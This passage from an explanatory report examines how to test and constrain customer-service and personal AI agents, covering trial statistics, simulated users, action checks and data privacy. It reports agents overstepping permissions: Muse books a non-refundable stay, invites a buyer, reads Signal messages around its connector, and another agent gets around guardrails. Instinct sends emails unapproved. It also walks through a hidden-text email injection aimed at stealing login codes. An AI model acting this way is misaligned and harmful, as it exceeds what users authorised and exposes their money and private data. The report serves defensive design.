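The Princeton team's overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Over 24 months of model releases, it rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. This difference matters because consumer agents vary in the same way. Nubank's agents resemble those in τ-bench, with a few tools and a written policy, while a personal agent such as Muse, which works across the open web, has more in common with those in GAIA.

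Newer agents are substantially more accurate than older ones, but the overall score does not reflect this because it excludes accuracy by design. Robustness, one of the score's three parts, was also close to its maximum for many models, which left little room for improvement. The result shows that the remaining failures are still hard to predict. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can approach a task in more ways.

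The researchers list several limits. They used two benchmarks, each with a single scaffold (the software that connects the model to its tools), and a different scaffold could change the results. Where possible, they set the models to choose their most likely output every time, which may make agents look more consistent than they would be in use. The choice of measures and weights is partly subjective. They did not test the agents against deliberate attacks.

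Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs its own measures because two agents with equal accuracy can still differ in whether anyone can anticipate their failures. They accept that a perfect model would also be reliable, since it would always succeed and could always be certain, but argue that current models are far from perfect.

An agent that succeeds 99% of the time cannot score below 0.96 for outcome consistency, so on that measure high accuracy guarantees high reliability. The most capable models also broke the fewest rules on τ-bench. But an agent with a 99% success rate could still far exceed its limit on irreversible losses, and with so few trials, neither its accuracy nor its Princeton scores would reveal this.

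### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose an agent fails at a true rate of p. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean run at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If an agent completes 300 trials without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 1%. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, it needs about 47,000 trials in total.

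The invented bank in the section on error budgets tolerated one irreversible loss per million conversations. Showing that an agent meets that rate would take three million clean trials. If the bank tested only conversations that involve an irreversible action, it would need 150,000 clean trials, because the tolerated rate per action was one in 50,000. Yao and colleagues paid about 61 cents per simulated conversation in 2024, including the simulated customer. At that price, 150,000 trials would cost about US$92,000, which a large bank can easily afford.

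Making the trials representative is harder. The rule assumes that they are independent and drawn from the same mix of requests that the live service will receive. A tester could reach 30,000 trials by running the 26 sound airline tasks more than 1,100 times each, but would learn mostly about those 26 tasks. Even if they were a random sample of all kinds of request and the agent never failed one of them, it could still fail every time on up to 11% of all kinds. Thousands of different tasks, ideally based on past conversations, give better evidence than many repetitions of a few.

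The trials also need a check that detects failures. The τ²-bench checks caught only about half of the slightly wrong outcomes on 33 tasks. With a check that misses half of all failures, a company needs roughly twice as many clean trials for the same assurance. Every change to the model or its instructions also weakens the evidence, because the earlier trials tested a different agent. For the rarest and most serious errors, testing before launch can rule out a bad agent but will seldom prove that a good one stays within its allowed error rate, so a company also has to limit the harm an agent can do and release it to a few customers first.

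### What simulated customers miss

Hiring people to hold 150,000 test conversations for every new version is impractical, so large tests depend on simulated customers. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with real people. With GPT-5.2 as the agent, 451 people played the customer in τ-bench's 165 original tasks, and then 31 language models played the same customers. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Its failure rate with the most lenient simulator was therefore about two-fifths lower than with people.

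Simulated customers are easier to serve than real ones. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. A simulated customer tends to open with a full name, email address and order number, where a person might write only that they need help with a return. People also complained when the agent got things wrong, while simulated customers more often changed course politely. *UserProxyBench* (2026) describes a customer model that gives its phone number before the agent asks, which removes the step the task was supposed to test. The most common failure of simulated customers hardly affects the agent's score, so a tester who looks only at scores will miss it.

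In most model families, Zhou and colleagues found little connection between a model's general ability and how realistically it simulates a customer. When they instructed a model to behave more like the people in their study, some of its habits became more realistic, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point scale. Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people produced lower success rates than real people did, apparently because the models were bad at following the task instructions.

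The participants also judged whether the agent had succeeded, and they often disagreed with the automatic score. They said it had succeeded in 71% of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failures, and had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those it marked as passes. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that the automatic score misses much of what customers care about. That is probably right, but customers are poor judges of some errors. Jake Moffatt had no reason to doubt Air Canada's chatbot until the airline refused his refund. Some of the disagreement must also come from wrong answer keys in the original tasks. A company needs both measures, because the automatic score can reveal a wrong refund that the customer never noticed, and customer ratings can reveal that a correct refund took twenty frustrating messages.

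Even the human participants were playing a role with no money at stake, and most were English speakers in the United States, whereas Nubank's customers write mainly in Portuguese and Spanish. On the tasks that Yano and colleagues did not need to repair, most models did worse in Japanese than in English. The small model Qwen3.5-9B fell from 72% to 35% on the shop tasks, although some of the drop may come from the simulated customer, which also followed its instructions less faithfully in Japanese.

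τ-bench's simulated customers are also who they claim to be. A bank's agent will meet people who pretend to be someone else and will try a hundred wordings to get a card sent to a new address. A random sample of ordinary requests says almost nothing about how often they will succeed, because they will keep using whichever wording works.

Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulated customers to compare many versions of an agent, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every area the agent covers. If the ranking changes when people replace the simulated customers, the company should not rely on the simulated result.

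## Limiting what the agent can do

A company that can't prove through testing that its agent is safe also has to restrict what the agent can do. Most of these restrictions apply after the model proposes an action and before the company's systems carry it out.

### The path of a refund

A customer of the invented bank writes that it charged her the same US$40 fee twice. The agent finds both fees and decides to refund one. The model can only request the refund, by writing a short piece of structured text that names the refund tool and gives details such as the customer, the charge and the amount. Ordinary software reads this text and controls whether the tool runs, so the bank can add as many checks as it likes before any money moves.

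The software first checks whether the agent has permission to take an action. An agent that answers questions about card delivery may have no refund tool, and one that does should be able to use it only for the customer who is logged in. The software should take the customer's identity from the login and ignore any account number in the model's text, because a model that mixes up two account numbers could otherwise pay a stranger. Engineers at the software company Oracle follow the rule that an agent never approves its own actions, according to Oracle's *The Problem with Trusting the Model*. A separate layer of fixed rules allows or denies each action.

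The bank might also limit refunds to US$100 each, two per customer per month, and a maximum number per hour across all customers. The hourly limit protects against faults that affect many customers at once. If the agent normally pays 400 refunds an hour, the software could suspend the tool after 600 until an employee checks it. The faulty update in the section on error budgets affected 2% of conversations, or about 840 an hour. If it caused wrong refunds, the tool would stop after 29 minutes and the fault would affect about 400 customers, compared with 5,000 over six hours without the limit. The limit would also stop the tool on a day when unusually many customers were owed refunds, so somebody has to be available to restart it.

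Code can then apply the bank's business rules by checking that the fee exists, that the bank hasn't already refunded it and that the refund is no larger than the fee. A single comparison in the refund tool would have stopped the τ-bench agent that paid US$200 when the rules allowed US$100. Having the tool look up the amount, so that the model only identifies the charge, is safer still. But code can only check facts that the company has recorded, so it can't verify which fee the customer meant.

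A second model can help with that by comparing the planned refund with the conversation and the written policy, then approving or rejecting it. If it approves, the software shows the customer the charge and the amount and asks her to confirm. She will probably notice if it is the wrong fee, but she has little reason to object if the bank is paying her too much, and a fraudster will confirm any refund. Asking her to confirm therefore protects the customer better than it protects the bank.

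Finally, the payment system issues the refund and returns a result. It should pay only once even if the model sends the request twice.

### Nubank's rules for tools

Gupta and colleagues recommend building the data and action layers before writing any prompts, because those layers stay useful when the model changes. They base their rules for tools on the ways models go wrong.

Steps that always run in the same order belong in code. Nubank, for example, combined two delivery lookups into one tool. This prevents ordering mistakes, makes the agent faster, and leaves the model's reasoning for tasks that need judgement.

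Tools return only the fields that the model needs. A raw response from a bank's internal system can contain dozens of fields, which take up space in the model's context window (the amount of text it can process at once). The model may also rely on an irrelevant field, for instance by mistaking the date someone last edited a delivery record for the delivery date.

The agent confirms an outcome only when the system explicitly reports success. A request for a replacement card, for example, can time out or return an ambiguous result. If the agent still says the card is on its way, the customer may wait for a card that was never ordered and have no reason to write again until it fails to arrive.

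Each tool also comes with a description, the expected inputs and outputs, examples, and guidance on when not to use it, because these details form part of the model's instructions.

Nubank's move from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 shows why a company should put rules in code where it can. Without being told to, GPT-4.1 looked up a customer's data before replying. GPT-5 followed instructions more strictly and skipped the lookup unless the prompt required it. The team fixed this by adding one instruction. The next model may interpret that instruction differently, but a US$100 limit in code will work the same way with any model. Gupta and colleagues did not measure how much each tool rule contributes, so the case for the rules depends on their reasoning and the team's experience.

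The bank restricts its agents most tightly on credit. The credit-limit agent explains what makes up a customer's limit and suggests other forms of credit when an increase is unavailable. The debt agent simulates instalment plans and guides the customer through the offers. Neither makes unconstrained or irrevocable decisions, because the bank's regulated processes still apply.

There are good reasons for this beyond regulation. A customer can see that a refund is wrong, but usually can't tell when the bank has wrongly refused them credit. A loan that a customer can't afford may harm them for years. The bank may also have to explain a refusal, and a language model's explanation of its decision may not match what produced it. Brazilian data-protection law lets people request a review of credit decisions that software makes alone. The word "unconstrained" does leave Nubank some room, so an agent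 could presumably still record that a customer accepts an instalment plan that the bank's existing rules allow.

### Muse's Sentinel and Chrome's critic

Meta cannot write business rules for every website that Muse might visit, so it relies more heavily on the Sentinel, the second agent on each user's virtual machine. Meta (2026) says that the system keeps the Sentinel separate from Muse. When Muse plans an action that would reach outside the machine, the Sentinel checks whether a policy already authorises it. If none does, the Sentinel asks the user, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026). It can also block the action. Axios reports that users can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time.

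Some of Muse's limits don't depend on the Sentinel's judgement. Muse can use a stored password without seeing it. For purchases, a payment service called Link issues a card number that works only once, so a shop that keeps the number can't charge it again.

A Meta vice-president wrote in a company blog post that Muse can't override the Sentinel, as SiliconANGLE reports. Muse could still find a way around a restriction. In the week of the launch, Meta employees reported serious flaws, including an agent that got around guardrails and exposed someone's private photos, according to The Business Times' *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps to send emails*.

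Google had published a comparable design nine months earlier for agents that act inside its Chrome browser. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which checks whether each proposed action serves the user's stated goal. Google is mainly concerned about prompt injection, in which someone places instructions for the agent in a web page or a product review. The agent has to read such pages and can be misled by them, but the critic receives only a description of the proposed action, so the page can't mislead it directly. If the critic rejects an action, the agent has to revise its plan, and after repeated failures it can return control to the user.

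The critic's isolation also has a drawback. If the description of a hotel booking omits that the rate is non-refundable, the critic can't detect the omission. Meta's launch announcement doesn't explain how much of the conversation or the web page the Sentinel receives, so it is hard to tell whether Muse has the same weakness.

Chrome combines the critic with fixed rules. Its design separates sites the agent may only read from sites where it may also click and type, although the first version tracked only the second group. Chrome also has a list of sensitive sites, such as banking sites, and asks the user before the agent opens one. A list doesn't help much with purchases and messages, which can happen on any site. For these, Parker promises only that the agent "will try to pause" and get permission or have the user complete the step.

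Both companies therefore use separate models to propose and approve actions. Meta says its Sentinel mainly checks whether the user has authorised an action, while Google's critic checks whether the action helps with the task. A booking can be within the user's permissions and still not be what the user wants. Neither company's announcement gives an error rate for its checks.

### The Airbnb booking and the keyboard sale

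The employee who reported that Muse had booked an Airbnb stay without permission could not get the money back because the booking was non-refundable. Meta says Muse checks with the user before purchases. Either that check failed, or Muse treated some earlier permission as covering the booking, or the employee approved it without realising. The one-sentence account in The Straits Times doesn't show which. Meta described the cases Reuters raised as "isolated incidents", and a single report can't show how common such bookings are.

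A better-documented case dates from late September, when Matt Robb was selling a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and Muse was answering the buyers. Muse accepted an offer, told a buyer where to come and arranged a pickup between 8 and 10 p.m. Robb wasn't home when the buyer came to his building, but Muse sent an automated message that read "Yep, I'm here!", according to Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace*. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) reports that Robb had given Muse standing permission to send Marketplace messages but expected it to ask again before anyone visited. The evidence comes from Robb's account and his messages, which don't show why Muse treated the pickup as approved.

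Robb gave Muse permission to use a tool for sending Marketplace messages, and the harm came from what Muse wrote in them. The same permission covered answering a question about the keyboard's condition and inviting someone to the seller's home. A developer could require separate permission to share an address or agree to a meeting, or have a second model check each message for commitments. The permission would then match what users think they are agreeing to.

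### How much protection do the layers give?

Suppose an agent proposes a wrong action in 1 of 1,000 cases. A checking model misses 10% of these, and the user overlooks half of the rest. The share of actions that are wrong and go through is

1/1,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 1/20,000

This is a large improvement, but the hypothetical bank could tolerate only one irreversible error per 50,000 such actions. At 1.5 million of these actions a month, the limit would be 30 errors, and the bank would have 75.

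Even the figure of 1 in 20,000 is correct only if the misses are independent, meaning that the user is as likely to notice an error the checker missed as any other error. If the user overlooks half of all errors, including every one the checker missed, the rate is 1 in 10,000, or 150 errors a month. The difference grows with more layers. Three checks that each miss 10% of errors let through one error in 1,000 if their misses are independent, and one in ten if they all miss the same errors.

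In practice, different checks often miss the same errors, partly because some errors are hard for anyone to see. The checker and the customer will both notice a payment of US$4,000 instead of US$40, but both may miss a refund of the right amount for the wrong fee. The checks may also depend on the same faulty information. If the bank's records list a fee that the customer never paid, the agent, the code and the checking model will all treat a refund of that fee as valid.

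A checker built on the same model as the agent may misread a policy in the same way. *Look Before You Leap* (2026), a paper on agents that run commands and edit files, argues that a model can't reliably catch its own mistakes by introspection. It also describes silent failures, in which a wrong action appears to succeed and so doesn't trigger any later check.

The wording of the confirmation request can introduce another shared error. If the agent writes that it will refund the duplicate fee, but its tool call names a different charge, the bank will refund a charge the customer didn't approve. Software should therefore generate the request from the tool call. People may also read less carefully when they know another system has already checked the action.

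A company can measure how often its checks miss the same errors by planting wrong actions in test conversations and counting how many get past every check. Multiplying the checks' separately measured miss rates usually underestimates the share that gets through.

Checking models also reject correct actions. Of the bank's 1.5 million actions a month, 1,500 would be wrong, and a checker that missed 10% of these errors would catch 1,350. If it also rejected 2% of the correct actions, it would block about 30,000 of them, or 22 for every error it caught. The affected customers would have to wait, explain the request again or speak to an employee. The 2% rate may be optimistic, because Nubank's LLM judges agreed with its experts in 73% to 89% of cases on four tests after optimisation. However, those judges were grading conversations rather than planned actions.

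### Checks reserved for write actions

Checking only the steps that can do harm can limit interruptions. Cuadron and colleagues found that failures on τ-bench depend mostly on write actions, and they based a safeguard called SABER on this result. Write actions made up 14% to 18% of the steps in their runs, so asking for confirmation before each one interrupts the user about once every six steps.

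SABER uses an auxiliary model to check whether each step the agent proposes is a write action. Lookups go ahead immediately. Before a write action, the auxiliary model reminds the agent of the relevant rules, describes the planned action in plain language and asks the user to confirm it. It also summarises older parts of the conversation and retrieves only the relevant ones, because agents make more errors as conversations grow longer.

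The researchers tested SABER on their corrected versions of the airline and shop tasks. The table gives the average success rate over three runs.

| Model | Airline without SABER | Airline with SABER | Shop without SABER | Shop with SABER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 58.5% | 78.2% | 66.9% | 77.7% |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | 82.0% | 81.4% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.1% | 80.3% | 82.3% | 81.0% |

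The weakest model gained the most, and Claude did slightly worse on the shop tasks. Across the original and corrected tasks, 2 of the 12 comparisons show a small decline, although the paper calls the gains consistent.

Qwen3-Thinking gained about 20 percentage points on the airline tasks when its auxiliary was a different model from the same family, but only about 10 points when it acted as its own auxiliary. This fits the argument that a model tends to miss its own errors, but the auxiliary also writes the reminders and summaries, so better checking may not explain the whole difference.

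When tested separately on the airline tasks, the reminder raised Qwen3-Thinking's success rate from 58% to 68%, and confirmation raised it to 68.7%. Together they raised it to 78.7%. In the shop, either one alone brought the rate to almost 81%, but adding the other lowered it to 77.7%. A reminder requires no effort from the customer, so a company should try it before adding another confirmation.

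Cuadron and colleagues tested the confirmations on a language model that played the customer. The model had written instructions stating what the customer wanted, and it was never distracted. The researchers acknowledge that simulated users simplify human feedback. Real customers would probably catch fewer errors, which weakens the evidence for confirmation but not for the reminder.

After the user replies, SABER also carries out the next action without checking it again. This prevents an endless loop of questions, but it seems to let the agent revise a rejected action and carry out the new version unconfirmed. A bank should tie each confirmation to one exact tool call and ask again if any detail changes.

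### Approval fatigue

People who are asked to approve many actions may start to approve them without reading. According to Axios, Meta's executives gave this as a reason not to ask about every small action. Muse lets lower-risk tasks proceed once the user has authorised them. Docker's *The 3Cs* calls the problem "consent fatigue" and argues that people can't meaningfully review hundreds of actions. Docker has an interest in this argument because it sells software that isolates programs. Neither source gives figures to support the claim.

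Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how often users of consumer agents approve requests without reading them, so the 50% in the arithmetic above is an assumption. A high approval rate wouldn't show that users skip the reading, because most requests are correct and deserve approval. A developer would learn more by showing volunteers some deliberately wrong requests and counting how many they approve.

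People may stop reading the requests because errors are so rare. If the checker has removed 90% of the errors, only about one request in 10,000 is wrong by the time the user sees it. Someone who approves ten a day would see a wrong one about every three years. As the earlier checks improve, users get less practice at finding errors and have less reason to look.

### What a confirmation costs

Each request for approval also makes the agent less useful. If Muse finds a concert ticket at 3 a.m. and waits for approval, the ticket may be gone by morning. The user can avoid this by giving Muse standing permission to buy, but it may then make a purchase they don't want.

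A company can estimate when a confirmation is worth its cost. Suppose each one takes ten seconds, which the company values at five US cents of the customer's time. If one request in 10,000 is wrong and the customer notices half of those, one confirmation in 20,000 prevents an error. Confirmation is then worthwhile only when an error would cost more than US$1,000. Confirming a US$40 refund would save a fifth of a cent on average.

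That estimate assumes ordinary conditions. During the faulty update, two-thirds of all refunds would be wrong, and a confirmation that cost five cents would save more than US$13. The bank can't predict when such a fault will occur, but it could detect one by asking for confirmation of a random 5% of small refunds. It would receive about 20 objections in the first hour of the fault, compared with almost none in a normal hour.

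For larger amounts, the company can sometimes make the action reversible. It could hold a payment for ten minutes while the customer can still cancel it, or let a travel-booking agent book refundable rooms without asking and seek approval only for the others. The customer then has time to correct a mistake without approving every booking. However, refundable rooms often cost more, and some payments are too urgent to delay.

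## Keeping each customer's data private

An agent can expose a customer's data without moving money or changing a record, for example by mentioning one customer's balance in a reply to another. Limits on refunds don't prevent this, and the exposure can't be undone. The hypothetical bank in the section on error budgets therefore accepted only three exposures a month in 30 million conversations.

### Where a customer's data goes

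Suppose a customer of that bank asks why a transfer hasn't arrived. The software identifies her from her login, tools look up her transfers, and the results go into the text the model reads. The agent may also store notes for next time. The bank's logs record most of this, and if another company runs the model, that company receives much of it too.

A thief who gets past the login defeats most later safeguards, since every tool will treat the thief as the account's owner. Agents that help people recover lost accounts are an obvious target. Attackers took over 20,225 Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support tool, which let them in without a matching email address, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Meta's AI Support Bot Bypassed Email Verification, Exposing 20,225 Instagram Accounts*. The targets included the retailer Sephora and a senior US Space Force official. The article attributes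 the takeovers to a fault in the tool's code, so moving a check out of the model and into software isn't enough, and engineers also have to test every route into an account.

Once the customer has logged in, the tools should take her identity from the login, as with refunds. The database can also block access to anyone else's records, which protects customers even when an engineer makes a mistake in the tool. An agent that can search all past conversations may find another customer's name and debts, so its search tools should cover only approved articles and the customer's own history.

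The model may repeat anything it has read. An instruction to keep a field secret makes this less likely but can't rule it out, so the bank should withhold any data the model doesn't need. Nubank returns only the necessary fields to the model, which makes its agents more reliable and also protects privacy. To explain a late transfer, the model needs the transfer's status but not the recipient's tax number. A card-delivery tool could go further by returning only the fact that the customer lives in an apartment, and adding the address to the order without showing it to the model.

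If the software saves a note about one customer under another customer's account, the agent may reveal it to the wrong person weeks later. The bank can encrypt each customer's notes with a different key, so that a misfiled note is unreadable. Meta separates users more completely by storing each person's data and credentials on a separate virtual machine.

An agent that stores each customer's data separately can still reveal it when several people read the agent's replies. Instinct, a personal assistant from the US start-up Spear Street Technology, works through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. One user can add it to a group chat so that the others can try it, according to Al Bayan's *«إنستينكت».. مساعد شخصي ذكي أم حصان طروادة؟*. If an assistant draws on its owner's emails to answer a question there, the whole group sees the answer.

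Logging customer data or sending it to outside providers creates more copies of it. An employee with access to the logs may be able to read details that the tools kept separate, and a provider might keep the text or use it to train a model that later repeats parts of it. Contracts can forbid this, but the bank can't easily check that the provider complies, so it is safer to send less data.

Meta runs Muse and develops its model. According to Axios, Meta can use what people ask its models unless they turn this off. When Muse launched, Meta planned to release a confidential version by the end of 2026, in which the company could not see inside a user's virtual machine.

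### Muse and the bank balances

Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (18 November 2026) describes a possible failure of this separation. Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees reported unwanted behaviour by Muse.

One employee regularly received messages from Muse about weather and tides for fishing. In November, one of these messages also gave him bank balances of US$2,722.58 at Capital One and US$5,899.57 at Charles Schwab. He wrote that he had never shared his bank account with Muse or discussed banking with it, and feared it was sending him someone else's information. Other employees received messages about a childcare request they hadn't made, career advice they hadn't asked for and products they hadn't ordered. Many of these messages read like replies to questions somebody else had asked.

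Meta spokesperson Daniel Roberts called the cases "isolated incidents". He said many of the apparent mix-ups were hallucinations, or information the model had made up, and that Meta had already addressed them. In a story carried by The Straits Times, Reuters said it could not establish whether Muse had revealed other people's balances or invented them.

Meta's explanation is plausible, because employees also reported that Muse described purchases that never happened and made up prices for real ones. The exact cents don't prove a leak, since a model can make up a precise figure as easily as a round one. But Roberts said "many", not "all", and even one real leak would be serious. A member of the team behind Muse had also described a similar report in late September as a temporary glitch that the company resolved the same day. The fishing message came more than a month later, so either that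 fix was incomplete or the later message had a different cause.

The posts can't show how common the problem is, because nobody has published the number of conversations they were drawn from. Many also came from a group where employees report faults, and employees may be more likely than other users to recognise and report a possible leak.

### How to tell a leak from an invention

Meta could probably find out where the balances came from with a record of everything Muse read before it wrote the fishing message. If the balances appear in that text, Muse copied them, and the record of tool calls and stored notes should show whose they were. If they don't, Muse probably invented them.

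The message may instead have been a correct reply to another user that the software delivered to the wrong person. To detect this, engineers need to know which conversation produced each message and which account received it. Separate virtual machines wouldn't prevent this, because language models usually run on servers that handle many people's requests at once. ChatGPT had a comparable problem in March 2023, when a bug in a software library let some users see the titles of other people's conversations.

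Without these records, Meta could look for a user whose real balances match the two figures. A match on one balance would be weak evidence of a leak. Suppose a million users have connected accounts at both banks, with balances spread evenly between zero and US$10,000. That range contains a million possible amounts in cents, so on average one user would have the Capital One balance by chance. The chance that any of the million users would have both balances is about one in a million, so if Meta found such a user, the balances would almost certainly have leaked.

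If a search of customer records finds nobody with the balances an agent reported, the agent probably invented them, provided that the records are complete and cover the right date. Software should do the comparison, because having engineers read through a million people's balances would create a new privacy problem.

Muse's own explanation is much weaker evidence. If the employee asks where the balances came from, Muse will write a plausible answer, but it may not have access to the records that would show whether the answer is true.

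### Signal messages on Android and the Mac

Muse reminded another Meta employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. She had not knowingly given Muse access to other apps. A colleague replied that Muse's default setup on Android phones included permission to read push notifications.

Reuters worked with employees of Signal and of the AI Now Institute, a non-profit research group, to test whether Muse could read Signal messages. On an Android phone, Muse took the text from notifications. On an Apple laptop, it combined screenshots with Apple's accessibility tools for people with disabilities. Both methods bypassed the "Connector" tool that users rely on to choose which services Muse can reach. The same requests failed on an iPhone.

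Signal's encryption protects a message on its way between phones, but the recipient's phone has to display it, and Muse read it there. IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests* points out that Muse did not break the encryption. The testers had asked Muse to find the messages, so the tests show that it can reach them but not how often it does so unasked. Together with the two employees' accounts, the tests make it likely that the reminder was based on a real message.

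Meta says Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant, and Google says Android users must deliberately allow access to notifications. Even if both are true, users may be surprised by what they have allowed. Someone who taps "allow" during setup may expect help with calendar alerts, but the same permission covers every private message that appears on the screen, and the senders have no say in granting it.

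The Sentinel may not help much here. It checks what Muse sends to the internet and, according to Axios, controls access to connected services. But Signal wasn't a connected service, and its messages were coming into Muse's machine. A developer could apply the same kind of check to incoming data, so the agent has to ask before it reads from an app the user hasn't connected.

Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, called Meta's rollout "technologically reckless". She wants app developers to have a consistent way to mark their apps as off limits to agents, and she wants operating systems to enforce those restrictions. This would protect people better than a promise from each agent's developer. It could also let companies block agents that their users want, as some banks and retailers already do.

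Apple restricted the use of accessibility tools in a test version of macOS on 16 November, two days before the story appeared. According to The Straits Times, the update effectively closed the route that Muse had used. But IBTimes UK reports that permissions people had already granted stay in effect. Existing users may therefore need to withdraw theirs.

### What Instinct kept after a user disconnected

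A user who withdraws an agent's access may expect it to forget what it has read. Claire Vo, who founded an AI product company, disconnected the AI agent Instinct from her Google account at 11 a.m. and received a summary of her emails at 2 p.m. When she asked how, Instinct replied that it had kept earlier emails to search later. *Incident 1675*, in the AI Incident Database, supports the agent's own explanation. It reports that the last stored email dated from before she disconnected, and it found no confirmation that Instinct still had access to her account.

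The disconnect button appears to have worked as designed, but it did less than she expected. In October, Bhatia (2026) warned in *I've been using an AI agent for a month* that users had to request deletion separately through Instinct's dashboard.

Instinct updated its privacy policy on 17 November. According to Al Bayan, the company now promises to stop using and keeping data that came directly from Google Workspace when someone disconnects it, unless the law requires otherwise. For other services, disconnecting only stops new data from arriving. Older data may remain, including anything in the chat history, and the user has to ask for its deletion.

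SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns* reports that Instinct's terms of service gave the company a broad, perpetual licence to train models on users' material. The November policy excludes data that comes directly from Google Workspace from training and lets users opt out for the rest, except for material under safety review. Opting out affects only future training, so Instinct may keep using models it has already trained on a user's data.

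Few users will work out which of these rules applies to a particular email. A clearer design would let users who disconnect a service choose whether to only stop the collection of new data or also delete every copy of what was already collected. Deletion would have to cover search indexes, stored notes and summaries as well as the original messages, because a note can keep the most sensitive part of a deleted email, such as the user's appointment at a cancer clinic.

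### Instructions hidden in emails and web pages

The leaks so far have come from faults and broad permissions. An attacker can also cause a leak deliberately through prompt injection, which Google designed its Chrome critic to stop. The attack works because a language model receives its instructions and data as one stream of text and can't reliably distinguish which parts to follow.

Suppose a user asks her personal agent to summarise her inbox. An attacker has sent her an email containing white text on a white background, which she can't see but the agent can read. The text is an instruction to find her latest login code and send it to an outside address. If the agent complies, the attacker can use the code to log in to her account.

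Access to email is especially dangerous because many services send login codes and password resets by email, so an agent that can read the inbox can often get into the user's other accounts. Muse can use a stored password without seeing it, but this protects the account less if the agent can request a password reset and read the email. A developer could have ordinary software hide such messages from the model, although it would miss some unusual ones.

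The attack works only when an agent has access to private data, reads content from an untrusted source, and can send information out. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". The usual defence is to require a check by a person, or by software that the hidden text can't influence, before an agent can combine all three.

The design of Nubank's card agent nearly meets this rule. The agent reads private data, but most of the outside text it receives comes from the logged-in customer, and its replies go back to the same customer. Someone who tricks it will mostly see their own records. The exception is the tool that mails a card to a new address, which needs its own identity check.

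A general personal agent can't avoid the combination so easily, because people want it to read their email, browse the web and send messages. Its developer can remove one of these three abilities for each task. For example, an agent that summarises the inbox doesn't need to send anything, and one that compares hotels on unfamiliar websites doesn't need access to the inbox. Axios reports that Muse's users can set separate permissions to read and to write. An agent with only read permission can still leak private data, because opening a web page sends the page's address to the site's owner, and that address can contain a login code. A safe "read-only" mode therefore also has to limit which pages the agent can open.

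Another approach uses two models. One reads the web page but has no tools and no private data. It passes only a few fixed fields, such as a price and a date, to the second model, which can act but never sees the page. A date field can't hold an instruction to forward an email. Many tasks need more than fixed fields, though, and a free-text summary can carry a hidden instruction from the page to the second model. SiliconANGLE reports that Meta says it built Muse's virtual machine to keep some data away from the internet and from the part of the agent that can act, which sounds like a related idea.

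Companies can also train a model to recognise hidden instructions, but at consumer scale this isn't enough on its own. If the model catches 99% of malicious emails and an attacker sends one to each of a million users, 10,000 get through. The attacker can also test different wordings on his own account first.

Checks on outgoing messages are needed even when nobody is attacking. Bhatia reports that Instinct sent an email to a company's press representative while he was still drafting it. The investor Katie Jacobs Stanton said it also sent an email for her before showing it to her, and she then disconnected her account. Both emails were harmless. SC Media adds that users found Instinct easy to mislead with phishing messages, but gives no success rate. Developers could prevent such cases by having software hold every email until the user approves its exact text and recipient.

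### Nubank's safeguards and the problem of logs

Nubank's agents reach customer data through a login system that takes account of what the customer has consented to. The bank logs the inputs, outputs and errors of every tool call, masks sensitive fields, and limits who can read the logs and how long it keeps them.

In real conversations used for testing, Nubank removes or masks names and other direct identifiers and redacts sensitive financial details. The bank limits employees' access by role and time, and audits it. Its contracts forbid outside model providers to train on its data, and it sends them only reduced inputs. Gupta and colleagues describe these measures but report no test of how well they work, such as an attempt to identify customers from the masked conversations. They also don't say how long the bank keeps its logs.

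It is hard to decide how long to keep logs, because they help protect customers but also put their data at risk. The hypothetical bank needs detailed logs to find a leak, settle a dispute or notice that an agent has started to make mistakes. If it deletes everything after 30 days and finds a fault in the sixth week, it may not know which customers to warn. But a thief who breaks into the logs could read 30 million conversations if the bank keeps them for 30 days, and 365 million if it keeps them for a year.

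The bank can reduce this conflict by keeping different records for different periods. It might keep full conversations for 30 days. For several years, it could keep a much smaller record of whose data the tools returned for each reply, which account received the answer, and what action the agent took. This record contains no balances or messages, but the bank could use it to find any case in which a tool fetched one customer's data for another. The record would also help in a dispute like Moffatt's, which lasted more than a year. The bank would also need the exact words of the conversation in such a dispute, so it could keep the full text for any customer who complains.

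Masking involves a similar compromise. One of Nubank's LLM judges checks whether the agent asked for a complete delivery address, including the street number and postal code. If masking deletes the address, the judge can't check whether the customer supplied it. Software can instead replace each part with a label such as "postal code", which shows that the customer gave one without revealing it.

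The software could replace each balance in the logs with a code that it calculates using a secret key. Equal amounts produce equal codes, so engineers can trace a leaked balance by searching for a match, without seeing anyone's balance. Labels wouldn't allow this, because every balance would get the same label. Anyone who obtained the key could try a million possible amounts in seconds, so the bank has to store the key separately from the logs.

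A company doesn't need every conversation to test its agent. Nubank's five labelled datasets for the card agent each contain 90 to 888 samples, and Gupta and colleagues found that a few hundred good labels are enough to build an effective test. Improving the agent is therefore a weak reason to keep hundreds of millions of conversations. Live monitoring needs more data, but usually for a shorter time.

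### What data-protection law requires

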